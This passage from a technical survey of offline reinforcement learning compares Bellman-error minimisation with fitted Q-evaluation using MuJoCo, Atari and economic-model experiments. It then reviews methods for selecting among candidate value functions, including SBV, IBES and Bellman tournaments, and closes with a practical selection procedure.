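A Bellman error of 1 is therefore compatible with a value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5, the range is only 0.67 to 2, so the ambiguity comes mainly from long horizons. The value error reaches the upper end when it is the same in every state, and the lower end when two states lead to each other and have errors of equal size and opposite sign.

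Fujimoto and colleagues state the same range for average absolute errors under the target policy's discounted visits. The range holds for averages under the policy's stationary distribution, but it can fail for discounted visits. In the two-state process started from state 1, the discounted visits put weight 0.1 on state 1 and 0.9 on state 2. If the Bellman errors are 0 and 1, they average 0.9, so the range would limit the average value error to 9. But the value errors are 9 and 10, which average 9.9.

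To see whether trained networks produce such cancellation, Fujimoto and colleagues fitted value functions to a single trajectory of 1,000 steps in each of five simulated robot tasks. The target policy generated the trajectory, so no relevant transition was missing. They compared BRM, which minimises the empirical MSBE, with FQE and with regression on the observed returns. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the average absolute errors were:

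| Method | Bellman error | Value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.41 | 23.39 | 56.9 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 | 11.7 |
| Regression on returns | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.0 |

The methods rank in opposite orders by Bellman error and by value error. Over the five tasks, the ratio of value error to Bellman error was between 38 and 77 for BRM, between 0.9 and 12 for FQE, and between 0.7 and 1.5 for regression on returns. BRM's value errors came in long runs of similar size and sign, which makes neighbouring errors cancel in the Bellman error.

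### Transitions missing from the log

An incomplete log makes matters worse, because the Bellman equation on the logged pairs then has many solutions. Suppose the log contains one transition, from s₀ to s₁ with reward 0, and every reward in the process is 0, so all true values are 0. Choose any number c and set

f(s₀) = c and f(s₁) = c/γ.

With f(s₀) = c and f(s₁) = c/γ, the Bellman error at s₀ is c − γ·c/γ = 0, but the value error is c. Conversely, f(s₀) = 0 and f(s₁) = −c/γ give a Bellman error of c at s₀, even though the value there is exactly right. By the telescoping identity, the value error at s₀ includes the Bellman errors at s₁ and beyond, which can't be measured from the log because it contains no transition from s₁.

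One state-action pair missing from the log can distort values throughout a process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an engine-replacement example. The engine has low or high mileage, the owner can keep or replace it, and the target policy replaces it only at high mileage. The log contains every state-action pair except replacement at high mileage. Rawat sets the value of that missing pair 10 too high and solves the Bellman equation at the other three pairs.

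The Bellman error is then zero at all three pairs, up to rounding, but their value errors are 9.00, 8.18 and 7.36. The discount factor is 0.9, and the missing pair's value is 10 too high. Keeping the engine at high mileage leads directly to the missing pair, so the value of keeping it is 0.9·10 = 9 too high. Keeping it at low mileage leads to the missing pair half the time, which gives an error of 8.18. Replacing it at low mileage leads back to low mileage, so the error is 0.9·8.18 = 7.36.

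Gradient descent can find such solutions without anyone constructing them. Yin, Luo and colleagues (*An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient with Neural Network Approximation*, 2022) trained networks in a deterministic grid world with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a trap and −0.01 for any other step. They used the optimality operator with γ = 0.95. The data contained every action in every non-terminal state but no transitions out of the goal, and training did not fix the goal's value at zero.

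In one run, following the full gradient of the squared TD error lowered the goal's value to −1.26. The target for entering the goal was then 1 − 0.95·1.26, or about −0.2. This is also the value of receiving a reward of −0.01 at every step forever, so the network could assign about −0.2 to every non-terminal state. Its loss was around 10⁻⁹, but its policy was bad. TD learning from the same initial weights had a higher loss, about 10⁻⁵, but found a good policy. Over 80 initialisations, the full gradient led to a bad policy 38 times and TD learning never did. Fixing the goal's value at zero would have ruled out this particular solution, because the reward of 1 would then have produced a large TD error.

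### The experiments with increasingly noisy logs

The main experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues tests both problems at a larger scale, on five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In each task, the target policy was an expert trained for three million steps with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The behaviour policy was a noisy version of this expert, with noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At level 0.3, for example, it took a uniformly random action 30% of the time and otherwise added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the expert's action. Each log contained a million transitions.

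BRM and FQE used identical networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the same discount factor of γ = 0.99, and ten random seeds per setting. To measure the value error, the researchers reset the simulator to each test pair and ran the target policy for 1,000 steps. They divided the average absolute error by the target policy's average true value, so an error of 0.5 means the values are wrong by half that average.

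The simulator and the target policy are both deterministic, so each TD error is exactly the Bellman error. The double-sampling problem therefore can't explain any of the results. At noise level 0.5, the MSBE and the normalised value error were:

| Task | BRM: MSBE | BRM: value error | FQE: MSBE | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
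| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

FQE had a lower value error than BRM on every noisy log in every task, although FQE's MSBE was often hundreds or thousands of times higher. More noise also made BRM's Bellman error a worse guide to its value error. As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah, BRM's MSBE fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

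Most of BRM's value error on HalfCheetah must come from state-action pairs that the target policy visits but the log doesn't contain, because cancellation alone can't explain an error this large. The true values average about 1,382, so BRM's error was about 690. An MSBE of 0.09 implies an average absolute Bellman error of at most 0.3. If the test data had followed the target policy's stationary distribution, the average value error would have been at most 30.

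BRM's fitted values depended little on the target policy. They were usually closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target policy's, and often close to zero. On the noisiest logs, BRM gave the same estimates when Fujimoto and colleagues replaced the expert target policy with a weaker one.

### Why FQE did better

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute FQE's advantage to its approximation of the Bellman operator, which reduces value errors when the targets are good enough. Applying T to f replaces the value error at (s,a) with γE[Δ(s',π)], the discounted average error at the next pairs. If the regression is exact, one round of FQE reduces the largest value error on the log whenever the largest of these discounted averages is smaller than that error. A next pair missing from the log does no harm if the network's estimate there is reasonably accurate. BRM can instead lower its loss by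 changing that estimate.

In the log with one transition, let γ = 0.99, let all true values be 0, and let f be a table with one entry per state. Suppose f(s₁) = 0, which is correct, and f(s₀) = 10, which is wrong. FQE sets f(s₀) to 0.99·0 = 0, the correct value. Gradient descent on the squared TD error changes both values and stops near f(s₀) = 4.95 and f(s₁) = 5.00, so f(s₁) is now wrong too.

FQE has no such advantage if the target is wrong. Starting from f(s₀) = 0 and f(s₁) = 10, FQE sets f(s₀) to 9.9, whereas BRM by gradient descent stops near f(s₀) = 5.00 and f(s₁) = 5.05. Both methods then have zero Bellman error, but BRM is closer to the true values.

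The explanation therefore depends on how well the network generalises to pairs outside the log, and an analyst can't check this because the condition involves the unknown value errors. The network also has to generalise well during training, when its features may still be poor, and Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this makes FQE sensitive to hyperparameters. Some of their FQE runs diverged on HalfCheetah at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and they left these runs out of the averages, so the reported accuracy at those settings covers only the runs that did not diverge.

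### Later comparisons with neural networks

Rawat repeated the comparison in 2026 on a standard economic growth model, in which an agent divides output between consumption and capital. Each state combines one of 50 capital levels with one of two productivity levels, and productivity changes at random. An optimal policy generated 2,000 transitions, but they covered only 11 of the 4,795 feasible state-action pairs, or 0.2%. Rawat trained a network with each method for 50,000 steps on ten random seeds and measured the value error over all feasible pairs.

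| Measure | BRM | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared TD error on the log | 0.00014 | 0.21 |
| Mean absolute value error, all pairs | 7.38 ± 0.06 | 7.31 ± 0.11 |
| States where the chosen action is optimal | 7.2% | 6.0% |

BRM's loss on the logged data was about 1,500 times lower than FQE's, yet their value errors were statistically indistinguishable. This supports the claim that the Bellman error on a narrow log gives no information about values elsewhere. The result does not reproduce FQE's advantage, but a tie was likely because neither method had data on 99.8% of the state-action pairs over which the value error was averaged. Both methods also learned the optimal Q-function, with a maximum over next actions, rather than the value of a fixed policy.

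Random productivity also brings back the noise term that the MuJoCo experiments excluded. In the model's closed-form solution, the optimal values at the two productivity levels differ by about 0.72. If productivity stays the same with probability 0.8, the true value function has a mean squared TD error of about 0.08. BRM's error was more than 500 times smaller, which is possible only if its next-state values are nearly equal at the two productivity levels. Rawat's result therefore reflects both missing data and double sampling.

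Evidence from online learning is more favourable to residual minimisation. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) studied networks that predict the discounted frequency of future features, from which an agent can compute values for many reward functions. They compared the usual TD-style update with the full gradient of the squared Bellman residual, which also differentiates the target. The full gradient produced lower residuals and the highest final return in all five domains tested. With random transitions, averaging the target over several next states improved the return further.

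However, these agents collected their own data while learning. An agent that overestimates an action will tend to try it and observe the result, which provides data that an offline log may lack. The study also measured success by the agent's return, so it did not test whether the predicted values were accurate. The finding still shows that the full gradient can work with neural networks.

For offline evaluation, Biswas and colleagues cite the cancellation problem as one reason to test the Bellman error against weighting functions instead of minimising its square. Weighting preserves the signs of the errors. The ideal weight is d^π/μ because, by the telescoping identity, the weighted average of the Bellman error, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the error in the return. With γ = 0.99, a constant offset of 1 in the value function gives a Bellman error of 0.01, and dividing by 1 − γ recovers the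 return error of 1. Other weights don't guarantee this equality, and the ideal weight exists only if the log covers the target policy.

### How far coverage rescues the Bellman error

One could reply that the Bellman error remains a valid objective under coverage. The noisy MuJoCo logs don't contradict the coverage bound, because the density ratio is infinite at every noise level above zero. Actions are continuous and the target policy is deterministic, so the added noise makes each logged action differ from the expert's.

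The results without noise support the reply. When the target policy generated the log, BRM's value error was at most 0.16 in every task. Fujimoto and colleagues also pooled the functions that BRM had fitted at all noise levels and measured their Bellman error and value error on data from the target policy. The correlation between the two errors was between 0.74 and 0.99 in the five tasks. When they changed only the test distribution, to data with noise level 0.1, the correlation for the same functions was negative in all five, between −0.46 and −0.83.

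For FQE, the correlation between Bellman error and value error on the target policy's data was between 0.72 and 0.81 in four tasks but only 0.11 in Humanoid, even after the researchers removed the 30% of functions with the largest Bellman errors. They suggest that functions from the same method tend to have similar biases, so cancellation affects them about equally. This would explain why the Bellman error tracks accuracy within one method but not between methods.

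The bound can also be checked against the noise-free experiments. If we treat the test data as draws from the target policy's stationary distribution, the average value error is at most 100 times the square root of the MSBE. The table shows this limit divided by the average true value in each task, which puts it in the same units as the measured error.

| Task | BRM: limit | BRM: measured | FQE: limit | FQE: measured |
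|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | below 0.02 | below 0.01 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.02 |

For BRM, the limit on value error is useful because it is at most about three times the measured error wherever the reported figures allow a comparison. For FQE on Ant and Humanoid, the limit exceeds the average value, although the measured errors were only 0.11 and 0.02. With good coverage, a very small Bellman error therefore guarantees reasonable accuracy, but a large one is weak evidence of inaccuracy. FQE was at least as accurate as BRM in all five tasks, even though its Bellman error was higher in four of them.

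## Choosing among value functions by their Bellman error

An analyst who runs FQE with several network sizes, learning rates and stopping times ends up with dozens of candidate value functions for one target policy. The analyst cannot compare them on held-out labels, as in supervised learning, because the log contains no values of Q^π. The choice among them matters. When Zitovsky and colleagues used FQE to rank policies for balancing a bicycle, the top three policies had an average return of 0.88 under one setting of FQE and 0.24 under another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three of four such tests, the value function ranked highest by FQE was also the one that its own algorithm and settings had produced.

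The Bellman error can be used to score these trained value functions. Flaws in the error matter less here than when it is the training loss, because gradient descent can lead to functions that have a low error only because of a flaw, while scoring is harmed only if one of the candidates happens to benefit from it.

The empirical MSBE on held-out transitions is the easiest such score to compute, but it adds a different variance penalty to each candidate. In the two-branch process, its expected value is 1/8 for the true function and 1/16 for (½, ¾, ¼). The wrong function therefore has the lower expected score, and more held-out data makes it more likely to be chosen.

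Jiang and Xie stress that having few candidates helps little. Even with two, one of them exactly Q^π, the corrected estimator needs an auxiliary class that contains Tf for each candidate f. The lower bound by Foster and colleagues uses a problem of this kind. Every selector therefore adds an assumption, either about a regression or about how the logged data relate to the candidates.

### Estimating the backup by regression

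By 2023 several studies had found that empirical Bellman errors predicted accuracy poorly, and many researchers had given up on them. Zitovsky and colleagues suggested that the studies had estimated the MSBE badly, that the logs had too little variety, or that every candidate had a high MSBE.

Their own method, Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), addresses the first. It fits the candidates on a training set of 80% of the trajectories. For each candidate f, it then regresses the targets on (s,a) to obtain an estimate g of Tf, and scores f by the average of (f − g)² on the remaining 20%. Because the regression's targets are fixed, held-out squared error is a reliable way to choose its settings, whereas FQE has no comparable way to choose its own.

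The candidates were estimates of the optimal Q-function, so the targets used the maximum over next actions, and success meant a high return for the policy that follows the chosen function. In two small problems, the empirical MSBE did well on the bicycle task, which has little noise, but badly on a much noisier simulated mobile-health trial with 30 episodes of 25 steps. Weighted importance sampling did well on the trial but badly on the bicycle task, because bicycle rewards usually arrive only after about 100 steps. SBV did well on both.

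The largest test used three logs from each of four Atari games, with 10 million training transitions per log. Most logs had 100 candidates, taken from two network designs at 50 stages of training. The table gives the average return of each method's top five choices, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible five and 100% the best. FQE ran on only one log per game because it requires so much computation.

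| Score | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Empirical MSBE | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

These results depend on which candidate functions are on the list. In a four-state example, among candidates with high MSBEs, the one with the smallest MSBE had a return of 0.185, while the best had 0.953. Once the list included functions with an MSBE near zero, the top choices were all close to optimal. On Atari, SBV also chose functions much worse than the best one available when the list held only the shallower networks, whose Bellman errors were large at every stage of training. SBV took almost a week per Atari log on six high-end GPUs, compared with under ten minutes on the smaller problems.

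For a fixed target policy, the regression targets become r + γf(s',π). Zitovsky and colleagues suggested using SBV this way to tune FQE. They expected it to work better there, because the goal is accurate value estimates, but they did not test it.

### Selecting a policy is as hard as evaluating one

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy from a list is no easier than predicting each policy's value, even though only the order matters for choosing.

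The proof turns any selection method into an evaluation method. To evaluate π, we add a new start state with two actions to the original process. One action gives a known reward x and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and enters the original process. We then use the selection method to choose between a policy that takes x and a policy that enters the process and follows π. Its choice shows whether the value of π is below or above x. We repeat this with new values of x, each time halving the interval that contains the value. If returns lie between 0 and 100, seven comparisons locate the value to within 1.

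Known lower bounds for evaluation therefore also apply to selection. Without further assumptions, selecting a policy to accuracy ε with A actions and H steps requires on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With two actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) is about 524,000. Selection can still be easy in particular cases, such as when all the policies on the list are equally good and any choice is right.

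Selecting by Bellman error needs more than evaluation does. For lists of approximate optimal Q-functions, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues require the log to cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates' own policies, and they require some candidate to have a small MSBE, at most ε_sub. If the selection method finds a candidate whose MSBE is within ε_est of the smallest, the chosen policy's return is within

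2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

of the best. More data shrinks ε_est but leaves ε_sub alone. With H = 10, C = 2, rewards of at most 1 and ε_sub = 0.01, the guarantee never gets below 2.8, out of a maximum return of 10.

In their example of what goes wrong, the candidates are 100 times the optimal Q-function q* and a noisy copy of q*. The first function ranks all actions correctly, but its Bellman error is 99 times the expected reward, so choosing the smaller Bellman error selects the noisy copy however much data there is. For value prediction that is the right choice, since the first function's values are 100 times too large.

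When the conditions hold, selecting by Bellman error can take less data than FQE. In a deterministic environment the squared TD error needs no correction, and in a stochastic one the regression used to correct it can be easy. The paper's method, Identifiable BE Selection (IBES), fits a function h to the TD errors instead of fitting g to the targets, and scores each candidate by the average of 2hδ_f − h². A good candidate's Bellman errors are close to zero everywhere, so a small network can represent them, whereas Tf is about as complex as the value function itself. IBES chooses the network size by held-out error.

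The experiments used cart-pole and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), each in a deterministic and a random version, with logs of roughly 10 to 1,000 episodes. All the Bellman-error scores did equally well on the largest logs, but IBES needed fewer episodes to reach that level than SBV or a version of IBES that fitted Tf. In the random versions, fixing the network at 32 hidden units led to poor choices even on large logs. The comparison between IBES and FQE depended on coverage. FQE did very well when the log covered all the candidate policies, while IBES improved, most clearly on cart-pole, when the log also contained near-optimal trajectories. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked better than using either alone.

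The Atari experiments used one million transitions from Breakout and Seaquest, half for training and half for selection. None of FQE, IBES or their combination consistently beat a random choice. In a separate test on the same games, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true returns was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout; a perfect ranking would give 1. On one Breakout list, IBES tended to choose functions from early in training, which had small Bellman errors because their values were small.

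SBV got better results on the same two games, but it used over ten times as much data and networks chosen for their low Bellman error. Either could explain the difference, though the shallow-network test suggests it was the choice of networks.

*Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026) treats the case of a fixed target policy. Each value function f is scored by the maximum, over functions h, of the average of hδ_f divided by the size of h, where the divisor is never less than 1. This floor keeps a tiny divisor from making the estimate very large, and it leaves the maximum equal to the root of the MSBE. The selection error from finite data falls as 1/√n, but the only experiment was on FrozenLake, a small grid game.

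### Building the function class from the candidates

All these scores need an auxiliary class, and another family of methods builds one from the candidates. Jiang and Xie describe the idea as moving between a learning view, in which F is large and has some structure, and a selection view of the same problem, in which F is a short list with no structure. If a learning method works whenever a structured class contains Q^π, we can take two candidates, construct the smallest class of that structure that contains both, and run the method on it. This class is realizable if either candidate is Q^π.

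The first method of this kind, Xie and Jiang's batch value-function tournament (BVFT), used piecewise-constant functions. It groups state-action pairs to which both candidates assign nearly the same values and computes the projected Bellman error on the class of functions that are constant on each group. Averaging within groups never increases the largest gap between two functions, so T followed by the projection is still a contraction, and Bellman completeness is unnecessary. The drawback is that there can be many groups, as many as 10,000 with values up to 100 and a resolution of 1. The guarantee therefore requires 16 times as much data to halve the error, instead of the usual 4. If the groups are so fine that each holds one transition, the score equals the squared TD error, which may be why the two scores nearly coincided in the cart-pole and Acrobot tests.

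Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the groups with linear features. For candidates f_i and f_j, the feature vector is simply

φ(s,a) = (f_i(s,a), f_j(s,a)).

The weights (1, 0) give f_i and (0, 1) give f_j. If one of the two is Q^π, its weights solve the LSTD equation Aθ = b for this pair. Substituting (1, 0) into Aθ − b leaves two averages, f_i·δ and f_j·δ, where δ is the TD error of f_i. So the whole method, LSTD-Tournament, is to compute for each candidate

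max over k of |average of f_k·δ_{f_i}|

and choose the candidate with the smallest result. There is nothing to fit or tune. With 15 candidates it takes 225 averages.

The condition is that the 2×2 matrix A for Q^π and each rival is invertible. It acts as a coverage condition because A depends on μ. If a rival also scored zero, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would solve Aθ = b, so A would map their difference to zero and could not be invertible. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, both functions score zero, A is singular, and the tournament ends in a tie.

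In the two-branch process, the true function scores 0 and (½, ¾, ¼) scores 1/16, so the tournament reverses the error of the squared TD score. A thousand transitions suffice, since the sampling error of each average is then below 0.006. The formal guarantee is far more pessimistic. It says that the error in the predicted return is at most

24V_max³/σ · √(log(8m/p)/n)

with probability 1 − p, where m is the number of candidates and σ is the smallest singular value of A over the rivals. For this pair σ is about 0.01, because the two functions are similar. With V_max = 1 and p = 0.05, the formula asks for over three billion transitions to guarantee an error of 0.1.

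Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their candidates were the target policy's value functions in 15 altered simulators with different gravity or noise, which avoided relying on FQE runs that might diverge. The logs had 3,200 transitions. LSTD-Tournament was the most dependable score and, to the researchers' surprise, generally beat selectors that could query the candidate simulators directly. Other scores sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed, and BVFT again mostly matched the squared TD error. Selection was hardest when candidates differed by a moderate amount, since very similar ones all predict nearly the same return and very different ones are easy to tell apart. The researchers answer the objection that Bellman errors correlate poorly with value errors by arguing that the cause is often missing data, which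 would defeat any method, and that the accuracy of the chosen function matters more than the correlation.

### Differences between candidates as test functions

Similar candidates are what hyperparameter tuning produces, so a guarantee that deteriorates for them is awkward. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, start from a different test function, the value error Δ = f − Q^π. Since the Bellman error is Δ(s,a) minus γ times the average of Δ at the next step, testing it against Δ gives

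E_μ[Δ · (Δ − γΔ(s',π))].

This average is quadratic in the value error Δ. If its absolute value is always at least κ·E_μ[Δ²] for some κ above zero, a small average implies a small value error directly, without using the MSBE. Δ is unknown, but f_i − f_j equals it when f_j is Q^π and approximates it when f_j is close to Q^π. The paper's method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), therefore averages h·δ for each f_i, where h is the difference between f_i and another candidate or the zero function. From the absolute value of each average it subtracts a quarter of |average of h·(h − γh(s',π))|, and the largest result is the score of f_i. The subtraction matters when no candidate is exact, because a very inaccurate rival makes h large, which would otherwise inflate even the best candidate's score. The penalty counters this because it grows with the square of h, while the average of h·δ grows only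 in proportion to h.

For the two similar functions in the two-branch process, where σ was 0.01, the ratio that κ bounds is 1, and the similarity between the candidates does no harm. A mismatch between the log and the target policy is still harmful, as the two-state process with γ = 0.9 shows. The two candidates there come from the class (w, 2w), with w = 5.8 the most accurate and w = −5 LSTD's solution. The last row weights each transition by the target policy's visits relative to the log's, with episodes starting in state 1.

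| Score (lower is better) | w = 5.8 | w = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared value error | 6.4 | 298 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 12.5 | 0 |
| PBV | 17.5 | 0 |
| PBV with occupancy weights | 0 | 26.4 |

Both unweighted tournaments choose the wrong function because they test the same equation that LSTD solves. The ratio is only 0.08 here. Under the distribution of the target policy's own visits, the required inequality always holds, with a constant of 1 − √γ, and the weighted version chooses correctly. The analyst must estimate the weights, and the paper supplies a similar tournament for choosing among the estimates.

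van der Laan and colleagues compared the scores on 3,200 validation transitions per setting. The table shows the average absolute error in the policy's predicted value, in units of return for Hopper. For DeepOPE, a benchmark of target policies for four simulated robots, it is a fraction of the range between the worst and best policies. The weighted version raises its weights to the power 1/5 to make them less extreme.

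| Score | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The normalised variant, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments, divides each test function by its standard deviation in the sample. This normalisation goes wrong if a function varies mainly on rare states that the sample misses. On Hopper, the tournaments had at most half the error of the squared TD score. On DeepOPE, all four tournament scores had errors of about 60% of the range between policies, against 73% for the squared TD error, so the choice of tournament hardly matters there. Weighting helped when the researchers built logs in which about a tenth of the trajectories came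 from the target policy.

### A procedure for several candidates and one log

Suppose the target policy is fixed and the log consists of trajectories.

1. Set aside whole trajectories before fitting anything, and add the zero function to the list as a benchmark. Its Bellman error is minus the expected reward. A candidate whose MSBE is no lower than this has a high error by the standard Zitovsky and colleagues used.

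2. Fit h to each candidate's TD errors on the training part, tuning it by cross-validation there. On the held-out part, compute the average squared TD error and the average of 2hδ − h². Apart from sampling noise, the first is never below the MSBE and the second never above it. If one candidate's upper figure is below another's lower figure, their order does not depend on the auxiliary class. In the two-branch process the ranges are 0 to 1/8 for the truth and 1/32 to 1/16 for its rival. They overlap, so there the order depends on h being right.

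3. Check h by comparing the average of 2hδ − h² with the average of h², which is SBV's score for g = f − h. They agree if h is the Bellman error. If h is twice too large, the first is 0 and the second is four times the MSBE. Since h = 0 also passes, try a larger class as well; if it clearly lowers the held-out regression error, the smaller one was inadequate.

4. Compute the tournament scores. For each pair, also divide |average of h·(h − γh(s',π))| by the average of h², where h is now the difference between the two candidates. A ratio near zero, or an average that changes sign when the analyst resamples the trajectories, means that the log can't separate this pair through the projected equation.

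5. Estimate the occupancy weights w and test them. For any function h, the held-out average of w·(h − γh(s',π)) should equal 1 − γ times the average of h over the target policy's starting pairs. Suppose the log contains only a transition from s₀ to s₁. Taking h = 1 at s₁ alone forces w to be 0, while a constant h forces w to average 1, so no weights pass. Then compute the effective sample size, which as a fraction of the log is (average of w)² divided by the average of w². The fraction is 61% in the two-state example. van der Laan and colleagues suggest discarding weights for which it falls below 1% or 5%.

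6. Compare the returns that the leading candidates predict. If these agree closely, the choice between them hardly affects the estimate.

No score is reliable if the weights fail the test in step 5, if every candidate's lower figure in step 2 is large, or if the log omits something that affects both the decisions and their results. Such an omission can't be detected from the data. A ranking that follows the size of the candidates' values is also suspect, as on Breakout. In these cases the analyst can report the range of returns the candidates predict, or collect a few trajectories from the target policy and use their returns to measure the value error directly.
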